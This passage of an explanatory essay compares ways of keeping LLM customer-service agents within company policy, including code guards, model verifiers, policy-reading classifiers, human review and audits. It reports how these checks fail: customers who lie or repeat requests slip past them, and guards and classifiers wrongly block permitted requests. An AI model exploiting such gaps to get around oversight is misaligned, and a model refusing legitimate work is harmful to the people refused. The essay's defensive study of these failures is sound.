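Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C, a system for enforcing such rules. Before the assistant can open an order, Agent-C looks for an earlier identity check, confirms that it succeeded, and checks that the identified customer owns the order. If any of these tests fails, Agent-C makes the model write a different request. It can intervene while an open model is still writing the request, but it has to prompt a closed model to try again.

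The researchers compared four arrangements on τ-bench tasks: a policy in the prompt alone; DynaGuard, in which a second model judges each action; AgentSpec, an earlier system of coded rules; and Agent-C. These are the results for the open model Qwen3-32B, where "completed" means that the assistant finished the task without breaking the policy:

| Arrangement | Retail: obeyed policy | Retail: completed | Airline: obeyed policy | Airline: completed |
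|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

The perfect scores are largely a result of the design, because Agent-C blocks any action that breaks the coded rules. They don't show that the rules captured everything in the policy. The completion rates are more informative. Agent-C completed twice as many tasks as the prompt alone, though AgentSpec completed slightly more of the airline tasks. DynaGuard's judge was a small model with 8 billion parameters, so its low retail score is weak evidence about model-based checks in general.

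Agent-C helped stronger models less. With only a prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed the retail policy in 93% of tasks, and Agent-C raised its completion rate from 76.5% to 80.5%. On the airline tasks, it obeyed the policy 70% of the time with only a prompt, and Agent-C raised completion only from 42.0% to 43.5%. Agent-C helped more against customers who set out to break the rules. In 17 retail tasks of this kind, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden goal five times without a guard and never with Agent-C.

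Agent-C also slowed the work, with an ordinary task on Qwen3-32B taking 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 without a guard. Yu and colleagues' simpler checks take microseconds, so most of this delay comes from Agent-C's method, not from checking rules in code in general.

### Limits on machinery

Anthropic requires hardware to have safety limits independent of the model if it could injure people and acts on a model's output without human approval. These include limits on quantities such as speed, force, temperature, pressure and dose. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services or if the person supervising it intervenes.

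Suppose a model controls an infusion pump whose own software limits delivery to 10 mg an hour. If the model requests 50 mg an hour, the pump rejects the request, whatever argument or hidden instruction led to it. But if the right dose for this patient is 2 mg an hour and the model requests 8 mg, the pump delivers the overdose. A fixed limit prevents the worst outcomes, but the model still chooses within that limit, which is why Anthropic also requires a qualified person who can watch the equipment and stop it.

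A pump usually has a state that is safer than the others, but the airline's assistant doesn't, so the guard's programmer has to decide in advance whom a failure of the notice database will harm. Reddy and colleagues' guards allow the action if they crash, so during a long outage they would waive fees for passengers who didn't qualify. Yu and colleagues' system blocks an action when it lacks a fact that the rule requires, so in the same outage it would charge passengers who did qualify.

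### Translating a policy into code

Programmers can write code that enforces the same speed limit very differently, even though this seems to be the easiest kind of rule to translate, since enforcing it means comparing two numbers. Lisa Shay, Greg Conti, Woodrow Hartzog and John Nelson tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, presented at a Stanford conference in April 2013 (Robohub, *We Robot Conference*, 2013). They used a sensor to record a car's speed over an hour-long commute, then asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of the speed limits (Practical Ethics, *Strict-ish liability?*). Given the same data, some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit.

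Suppose the sensor takes a reading every second and the driver stays just over the limit for two minutes. A programmer could count that as one offence, 120 offences, or none if the program allows a small margin, as a police officer might. Police officers rarely face this choice, because they stop the car and write one ticket. The programmers who worked from a legally reviewed specification differed less, but they still didn't all agree. Stanford CIS's *If you hate red-light cameras, you’ll really hate speeding ticket robots* quotes Hartzog telling a reporter that converting a simple law to code is "significantly more complicated than one thought".

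*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), a later paper by the same four researchers, argues that governments should preserve some inefficiency in enforcement, partly because people are better than machines at considering context. Company rules can depend on the same leeway. An airline clerk might overlook that a passenger bought a ticket four minutes after the notice, but a guard in code will not unless the airline writes a tolerance into the rule.

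Models can now do much of the translation from policy to code. In early trials between June and September 2024, researchers tested GPT-4o and two chatbots on the rules for SNAP and Medicaid, American programmes that help people on low incomes pay for food and health care. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* reports that the models converted policy to code better when the instructions were detailed and the logic was simple. Complex policies still required outside knowledge and human review. The chatbots also tended to leave conditions out, and their answers averaged 2 out of 5 for completeness when researchers asked for all of a programme's eligibility criteria at once.

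Later models have done better on narrower policies. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the retail rules for Agent-C, and an assistant using these rules scored exactly the same as one using hand-written rules. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model turned the τ²-bench airline policy into 16 prohibitions in a single call, which passed 32 of 33 hand-written tests. These policies describe a few actions in plain language, and the rules refer to tools that people had already built.

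Broad regulations are harder to check in code. In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) used models to extract rules from four documents, including parts of the EU's AI Act and HIPAA, the American law on medical privacy. Measured against human reviewers' work, the system found rules in 55% of the relevant passages of the AI Act and 76% of those in HIPAA. A model judged that only 59% of all the extracted rules, and a third of those from the AI Act, had an objective test for compliance.

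Datla and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 1 to score how closely each part of an extracted rule matched the human version. Even the best set-up scored only about 0.44 for conditions, which is the most worrying result for conditional rules. A model assigned these scores, so they are not error rates, but they suggest that a system can find the right sentence and still misstate when the rule applies.

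Yu and colleagues examined such drafts without correcting them. Of the 79 rules that a model drafted from the airline policy, 29 had defects that would have kept them from working properly, as did 7 of the 53 retail rules. One retail rule required the assistant to identify the customer before doing anything, which blocked the tools that look customers up and would have kept the assistant from helping anyone. A more capable model made some of the same mistakes, including writing a rule that would have blocked every action in the airline tasks.

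Ordinary software caught these defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools. It could not catch a rule that worked but meant the wrong thing. One instruction was to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model turned it into a ban on requesting payment *while* a bill was overdue. The researchers found the mistake by applying the rules to records of earlier conversations that had ended well. This rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those records.

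Rules that people have reviewed can still depart from the policy. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a model drafted 45 rules for the 43 tools in the three τ²-bench businesses, and people corrected them by hand. Two of the final rules were still stricter than the policy. The researchers knew this and separately counted the actions these two rules stopped. An operator could do the same.

### Actions and conditions that the code misses

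A guard can enforce only the rules that someone has coded. Yu and colleagues' guarded retail tasks still had 40 violations, 21 of which fell under two clauses that their system had never turned into rules. One clause limited where the assistant could send a refund. Other violations occurred because a confirmation rule covered most changes but not a change of address.

Other conditions depend on what the customer says. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes coded rules for the same airline and retail tasks. Its retail rules check the state of each order, but some of its airline rules depend on interpreting the customer's stated reason for cancelling. *PolicyGuard* warns that such coded conditions rely on lists of keywords and fail when customers use other words. A check for the word "ill" might miss a passenger who writes that she is in hospital.

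The requirement to get a customer's confirmation can also be ambiguous. If an assistant proposed three changes and the customer answered "yes", Yu and colleagues' main count treated that answer as permission for only one. When they let it cover all three, the violation rate without guards fell from 66.3% to 36.8% on the airline tasks, so a large share of the apparent violations depended on how the policy was read.

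*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) points out that a series of actions can also pass every individual check and still break the policy as a whole, without any component failing. One type it identifies is the cumulative sum violation. For example, if an airline wants to limit each customer to $500 in refunds but its guard checks only the size of each payment, an assistant can pay the same customer $400 three times. The guard needs to add up earlier payments, and whoever writes it has to realise this.

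### Stale data and changing rules

A guard can only be as accurate as the records it reads. If the airline's guard copies the list of notices every 15 minutes, it may keep waiving fees for up to 15 minutes after a notice expires. It may also charge passengers during the first 15 minutes of a new notice, when many are likely to write in.

Records can change between the check and the action. Kamath and colleagues' guarantee assumes that no other process alters the data while Agent-C is working, but many assistants and clerks at an airline use the same database. A passenger with two chats open could request a waiver in both. If each guard looks up the waiver history before either has recorded a new waiver, both will find none and allow the request. The standard remedy is to have the database check for earlier waivers and record the new one in a single step.

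The airline must also update the guard whenever it changes the rule. If it extends waivers to passengers who bought tickets on the day of the notice but edits only the assistant's instructions, the assistant will offer those waivers and the guard will block them. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* documents a product that generates guards from written policies, with one mode for generating new code and another for reusing code from an earlier run. An operator who edits the policy but stays in the reuse mode would presumably keep enforcing the old version.

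Large organisations find it hard to keep rules in code up to date even without AI. A state official told researchers running the 2024 benefits trials that updating the code in old systems was "a scramble". The updates often pass between a policy team, a technology team and an outside contractor, and any of them can misunderstand the change.

Some software already rejects forbidden requests, so it needs no separate guard, and adding one creates a second copy of the rule that must also be kept correct. The retail tools in τ²-bench enforce many rules this way. When Reddy and colleagues added guards to eight retail tasks, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. The drop could be chance, but the researchers traced much of it to a bug that made one guard block corrected requests the shop's own software would have accepted.

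### Finding and correcting errors in code

The studies largely support the argument that mistakes in code are easier to find and fix than mistakes in a model's judgement. Yu and colleagues could attribute nearly all of the remaining violations to particular missing rules or gaps in coverage, and they could test a draft on old conversations before any customer encountered it. Reddy and colleagues could see that the baggage guard was at fault and the cancellation guard was not. An airline that corrects a line of code changes the result for every later passenger, whereas adding a sentence to a prompt may not change what the model does.

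Where a rule depends only on the company's own records, this counts heavily against the fourth premise. The three conditions for an ordinary waiver take a few lines of code, and *LEANGUARD* needed only 583 lines for all three of its businesses. Writing and maintaining that code costs much less than thousands of wrong decisions. But the sceptic can still point to "serious hardship", which the airline's guard leaves entirely to a supervisor.

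Someone also has to look for the errors. The researchers found the baggage guard's 40 wrongful refusals because they had a correct solution for every task. An airline has no such list, and a passenger who is refused with a confident explanation may simply pay. Outsiders often can't check either. According to Digital Government Hub, no American government agency publishes the code that determines who is eligible for benefits. To find its own wrongful refusals, an airline has to record every request the guard blocks and have someone compare a sample of them with the written policy.

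## Second-model checks, referral to people and appeal

The airline's code guard can find a supervisor's approval, but it can't determine whether a hardship is serious or whether a passenger agreed to a new fare before the assistant booked it. For conditions like these, an operator can have a second model check the first, refer the case to a person, or look for mistakes afterwards and correct them. The sceptic's fourth premise is that none of these arrangements works at an acceptable cost.

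### How a verifier works

The verifier in *PolicyGuard*, a study from June 2026, runs each time the assistant tries to change a record:

1. The software holds the assistant's request.
2. It sends the verifier the request, the conversation so far, the full policy, and a checklist for that type of change, which a model has drafted from the policy.
3. The verifier marks each item on the checklist as met or not met. Its instructions tell it to trust facts that a lookup has confirmed, not facts that the customer has merely asserted.
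4. If it approves, the booking software makes the change. If it blocks the request, it sends the assistant a message of one to three sentences naming the missing step, such as an offer of travel insurance.
5. The assistant can then complete that step and try again.

The researchers tested this on the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, using the same model as assistant and verifier. They also tested Zwerdling and colleagues' code guards, which are generated from a policy and can look up records but don't read the conversation. The table shows pass^4, the share of tasks completed correctly in all four attempts.

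| Model | No check | Generated code guards | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The verifier's gains of 6 to 12 percentage points amount to three to six tasks. Tests that pool the three models support a real improvement, though chance could explain some of the gains for individual models. The code guards lowered two of the scores because they blocked too many legitimate changes.

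For GPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the whole gain came from the 24 tasks in which the assistant should refuse. Each model had handled 18 of them correctly in all four attempts, and with the verifier each handled all 24. In the other 26 tasks, where the customer was entitled to a change, GPT 5.4 still reliably completed only five and Gemini six. Like a code guard, a verifier that runs only on requested changes can't correct a wrongful refusal or a false promise made in conversation.

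The benefit was much smaller in retail and telecoms. With GPT 5.4, the verifier added one reliably completed task out of 114 in each.

According to *PolicyGuard*, a guard that sees only the request can't enforce 29 of the airline policy's 43 requirements, because they depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. But ten of the 29 depend only on a lookup, which ordinary code can perform. The other 19, such as getting a clear "yes" before a change, need a checker that reads the conversation. When the researchers hid the conversation from a simpler version of the verifier, the assistant failed all 104 attempts at legitimate changes. With the conversation restored, it succeeded in 26% of them.

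On legitimate tasks, the verifier also added about two to four turns to conversations that had averaged 18 to 23. It blocked between 37% and 58% of attempted changes, though the assistant could usually correct the problem in one turn. Replacing the GPT 5.4 verifier with the smaller GPT 5.4-mini cut the cost of each attempt by about 13% but halved the gain, from 12 points to 6.

### Mistakes that both models make

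Suppose an airline's assistant tries to waive the fee for 10% of the passengers who don't qualify, and its verifier misses 10% of those attempts. Only 1% of unqualified passengers then get a waiver. But a verifier that misses 10% of wrongful waivers in a general test may miss far more of the ones this assistant proposes. If both models misread "before the notice" in the same way, the verifier might approve 60% of the assistant's mistakes, and 6% of unqualified passengers would get a waiver.

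The *PolicyGuard* checklists contain errors of this sort. One model call drafted them and another reviewed them against the policy. The researchers then compared the checklists with the policy by hand and found 34 of the 43 requirements stated exactly, eight stated partly and one missing. The missing requirement forbids a change of cabin after the passenger has flown any part of the trip. The checklists also listed three free bags instead of four for some passengers, a mistake the reviewing model did not correct. The verifier also receives the full policy, which limits the effect of these errors, but it may miss conflicts between the policy and the checklist.

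A verifier can help even when it is the same model as the assistant. With the same policy and checklist, GPT 5.4's pass^4 rose from 46% to 50% when the assistant reviewed its own proposed changes, and to 58% when a separate GPT 5.4 verifier reviewed them. Perhaps a fresh call is less influenced by the plan the assistant has been following. A verifier from another company might share fewer of the assistant's mistakes, but the main comparison only paired models from the same company.

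A lie in the conversation can also mislead both models. The researchers had customers falsely claim a supervisor's approval in the 24 tasks that called for a refusal. With the verifier, GPT 5.4 reliably handled 21 of these tasks, down from 24 without the lie. The claim would not affect a code guard that checks for the approval in the company's records.

### Guiding the whole conversation

If a verifier runs only when the assistant requests a change, it can miss a step that should have come earlier. In telecoms support, an assistant may have to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to do and confirm that it worked, without itself changing a record. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) extended their earlier verifier to cover such procedures.

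In their system, a model first turns the policy into a flow chart, which the researchers checked by hand. Before each reply to the customer, a verifier reads the conversation, finds the first step the assistant hasn't completed, and gives the assistant its next instruction. Ordinary software stores the position in the chart, so the system doesn't rely on a model to track it.

With GPT 5.4, pass^4 rose from 46% to 62% on the airline tasks and from 19% to 61% on the telecoms tasks, where the order of steps matters most. The retail score barely changed, from 60% to 61%. Unlike the earlier verifier, this one helped customers who were entitled to a change. The assistant reliably completed nine of those 26 airline tasks instead of five. It did slightly worse on refusals, completing 22 of 24 instead of all 24. Giving the assistant the flow chart without a verifier barely improved the airline score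 and lowered the retail score.

Kang and colleagues also checked the order of events in 160 telecoms runs. With the guide, the assistant got the right result by the right steps in 56% of runs, compared with 17.5% without it.

They call their system "a probabilistic aid for policy adherence, not a guarantee", and warn against making it the only control on high-stakes actions. One reason is that it intercepts only the first unauthorised change after each customer message, so it doesn't stop an assistant that ignores the guidance and immediately repeats the request. The system also lets the conversation continue if the verifier crashes. An airline could put a code guard behind it to cover both gaps for any condition that code can check.

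### Classifiers that read a written policy

Other systems judge text instead of proposed actions. A traditional safety classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples without being given the policy, so a company that changes its policy has to retrain the classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two openly available models that read the operator's policy together with the text and return a verdict with their reasoning. An airline could give such a model its definition of hardship and revise it the next day. *SingGuard* (2026) similarly lets an operator narrow, extend or replace a default list of risks without retraining.

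OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test in which a model had to classify each text correctly under several policies at once. The larger model did so for 46.3% of texts and the smaller for 43.6%. As with the strict grading of the handbook tests, one mistake makes the whole text count as a failure, so the score for any one policy would be higher.

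OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than a model that reads the policy, and that reading a policy for every text takes time and computing power. In some fields it therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content and applies its slower internal model only to that content. Even so, the internal model's reasoning has taken up to 16% of the computing power used in some launches. The delay may be avoidable. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that selects the relevant policy and then judges the case, taking 58 milliseconds on average. It was right in 93.7% of 7,033 cases.

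AI systems find conditional rules harder than unconditional ones. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on listing every rule that a conversation broke, under policies averaging about 20 rules each. The best model, GPT-5.5, gave exactly the right list in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent. Its score fell to 35.3% when the policies also had exceptions that waived a rule and conditions that made one stricter. It fell to 12.9% when the researchers rewrote the policies in invented terms, so that a model couldn't rely on what it already knew about safety. A model that judged each of 20 independent rules correctly 95% of the time would score about 36%, so the 35.3% score is compatible with few mistakes per rule, though an operator with 20 rules would still find a mistake in most conversations.

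An operator can also screen a request before the assistant sees it. In *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) wrote nine policies for a technology company and had six open models judge 225 requests against them. Many of the permitted requests resembled forbidden ones. For example, one policy banned requests for session cookies or temporary session files, but a request to store the user's own working files for two days was permitted.

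The best model, gpt-oss-120B, scored 55.1%, while approving everything would have scored about 53%. This comparison understates the model's performance, because the test counted a correct refusal as a mistake if the model named the wrong policy. Judged only on whether it approved or refused, the model was right on 72% of requests. It let through only eight of the 105 forbidden requests, but it blocked 55 of the 120 permitted ones. The much smaller Gemma 3 1B scored 53.3% by approving nearly everything. An operator who saw only the two scores would think the models similar and miss that gpt-oss-120B often blocks honest users while Gemma 3 1B blocks almost nobody.

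### Referring cases to a person

An operator can limit the damage from such mistakes by sending difficult cases to its staff. Three circumstances favour a referral:

- *The system is unsure.* The model's stated confidence may be a poor guide, so an operator can run the decision several times and refer the case if the answers differ. This won't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.
- *The condition is vague.* If the airline hasn't decided whether a missed wedding counts as serious hardship, a supervisor can decide and record the answer.
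- *The act is hard to reverse.* A company can refund a fee next week, but it can't easily undo the public announcement of a dismissal.

Sometimes an operator can make the act reversible instead. The airline could let a passenger take the last seat on the evening flight and settle the fee afterwards, so that a slow review doesn't make her miss the flight.

Referral is expensive at scale. If a company makes 100,000 decisions a day and refers 3% of them at five minutes each, its staff spend 250 hours a day on review. If each person reviews for six hours a day, the company needs about 42 reviewers. At an assumed $30 an hour, the reviews cost $7,500 a day, or $2.50 per referred case.

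It is worth paying $2.50 for a reviewer who is always right if the expected loss without a review is higher than that. Suppose a wrong decision about a waiver costs the airline $80. If the assistant has a 10% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is $8, so the review is worthwhile. If the chance is 2%, the expected loss is $1.60, and the airline does better to accept the risk.

Verifiers aren't necessarily cheaper. Kang and colleagues put the fees for their guide at about $0.40 per conversation, or $40,000 a day for 100,000 conversations. For the same money, the company could have a person review 16% of them. A verifier that runs only before a change, or on a smaller model, should cost less. Neither design is obviously too expensive at these prices for an airline that charges $80 a change, which weakens the fourth premise in that case. The premise is stronger for a free service that earns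 a few cents per conversation.

The review workload is also far above average on some days. A storm that closes an airport brings thousands of hardship requests within hours, just when supervisors are busiest. If the volume triples, the airline needs 750 hours of review that day, and it has to bring in more staff, let passengers wait or refer fewer cases.

The rule for when to refer a case to a person is itself conditional, and models sometimes refer too early and sometimes fail to refer. In an audit of 18 failed runs, Kang and colleagues attributed ten to a verifier that transferred the customer to a person too early and eight to an assistant that omitted a transfer.

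### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

In the high-risk areas listed in its policy, such as credit and employment, Anthropic requires operators to have a qualified person "meaningfully review" the model's recommendation before anyone delivers it as advice or acts on it. The reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate it, a licence if the law requires one, and the authority to change the recommendation. The reviewer remains responsible for the result, and the person affected must be told that AI was involved. Anthropic doesn't specify how to distinguish a meaningful review from a cursory one.

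Reviewers may not look closely, because people tend to accept an automated system's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. This tendency is called automation bias. In a simulator experiment that Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 1998, every pilot shut down an engine in response to a false alert, although they had insisted in interviews that they wouldn't do so on such an alert. People can also miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. In a 2005 simulation, air traffic controllers used an aid that warned them about converging aircraft. When the aid failed, fewer controllers noticed the conflict than when they had worked without it.

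Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued in 2022 that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them. He said the policies therefore make flawed systems look acceptable, and that they also let an agency blame the reviewer for a system somebody else chose. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm, show by experiment that their proposed form of oversight works, and submit both claims to democratic review.

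A reviewer who corrects some mistakes can still leave the error rate almost unchanged by introducing new ones. Suppose 5% of an assistant's recommendations are wrong, and the reviewer catches 40% of those but also overturns 2% of the correct ones. The uncaught mistakes amount to 3.0% of all cases (5% × 60%) and the new mistakes to 1.9% (95% × 2%). The final error rate is 4.9%, barely below the original 5%, even though the company paid for a review of every case.

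One reply to Green is that an employer can measure and improve these rates. It can put recommendations it knows are wrong into the reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer catches. It can also ask reviewers for their own decision before showing them the model's. Skitka found that people made fewer such errors when they were accountable for the accuracy of their decisions. But she also found that teams did no better than individuals at noticing what the automation had missed.

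These methods answer Green's objection only if employers use them, and his proposal would require the evidence before the system goes live. An airline can avoid part of the problem by sending the supervisor the passenger's story and records in a hardship case without a suggested answer, so that there is no suggestion to rubber-stamp. The supervisor should see the original records because, in the handbook tests, the models' output often described rules as followed when the models had broken them.

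### Finding mistakes afterwards

People who are wrongly refused can help find the mistake if they know the reason. A passenger who is told "You bought your ticket at 3:10 p.m., after the notice came out at 2:45" can object that her receipt shows 2:30, but if she is told only "you don't qualify", she has nothing to check. The reason should come from the test that decided the case. OpenAI warns that its safeguard models' reasoning can contain language that doesn't reflect the policy they were asked to apply, so a passenger might receive a plausible explanation that had no part in the decision.

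A useful log records which version of the rule was in force, what each lookup returned and when, how the system judged each condition, and what it did. If the airline discovers that its assistant counted from the wrong notice, it can search the log for every passenger affected. It can also find people who opened one chat after another until they got a waiver. But a log doesn't identify mistakes by itself, because an accurate record of a wrong decision looks much like any other entry.

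Appeals reveal only wrongful refusals. A passenger who was wrongly refused a fee waiver may appeal if she suspects an error and thinks the fee is worth the trouble, but a passenger who was wrongly granted one won't. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 mistakes of each kind in a year and a tenth of the wrongly refused passengers appeal. The airline hears about 100 wrongful refusals and no wrongful permissions. If it adjusts the assistant on that evidence alone, it will keep making the rule more generous. Wrongful permissions can go unreported even when they harm someone with every reason to complain, such as the owner of an attacked computer system, who may never learn that a model helped the attacker.

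Anthropic's exemption from human review for wholly favourable decisions leaves a similar gap. The exemption covers insurance payments, approval of care that a clinician has ordered, and the granting of a healthcare service or public benefit. It protects people from delay, but if a decision is wrong, the insurer or the public pays. The required review won't find the error because it doesn't cover these decisions, and an appeal won't because the individual has no reason to object.

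To find wrongful permissions, an operator has to examine a large enough random sample of the permissions it granted. If 0.5% of waivers are wrong, a check of 200 has a 37% chance of finding no mistakes (0.995^200). If the airline checked 300 waivers and found no mistakes, it could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% are wrong. That may be enough for fee waivers but not for permission to attack computer systems, where the operator might check every case.

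The airline can also check whether similar cases got different results. It can search its log for passengers with the same notice, similar purchase times and no earlier waivers, and ask why one paid and another didn't. For hardship claims, it can have two supervisors judge the same stories separately. These comparisons can expose inconsistency even when nobody has settled the right answer, but they can't detect a mistake that the assistant makes every time. The random sample can reveal such a mistake if the reviewer reads the policy correctly.

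An appeal should go to someone independent of the original decision. If the airline sends it back to the same model with the same prompt, the model may repeat its misreading or change its answer merely because the passenger argued more forcefully. A supervisor who grants the appeal can help every later passenger in the same position, but only if the airline then changes its rule. Australia's government, by contrast, kept using Robodebt's method long after tribunals ruled against it.

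A policy in plain words is easier to revise than a trained classifier. OpenAI uses this flexibility when it releases a new model, often starting with stricter policies and adjusting them as it learns more about the risks. An airline that rules in favour of a bridesmaid can add missed weddings to its examples of serious hardship. It should first rerun old requests with the new wording, because a sentence meant for bridesmaids might also cover every wedding guest. It then has to update the assistant's prompt, the verifier's checklist and any guard together, and use the log to find the bridesmaids it has already charged.
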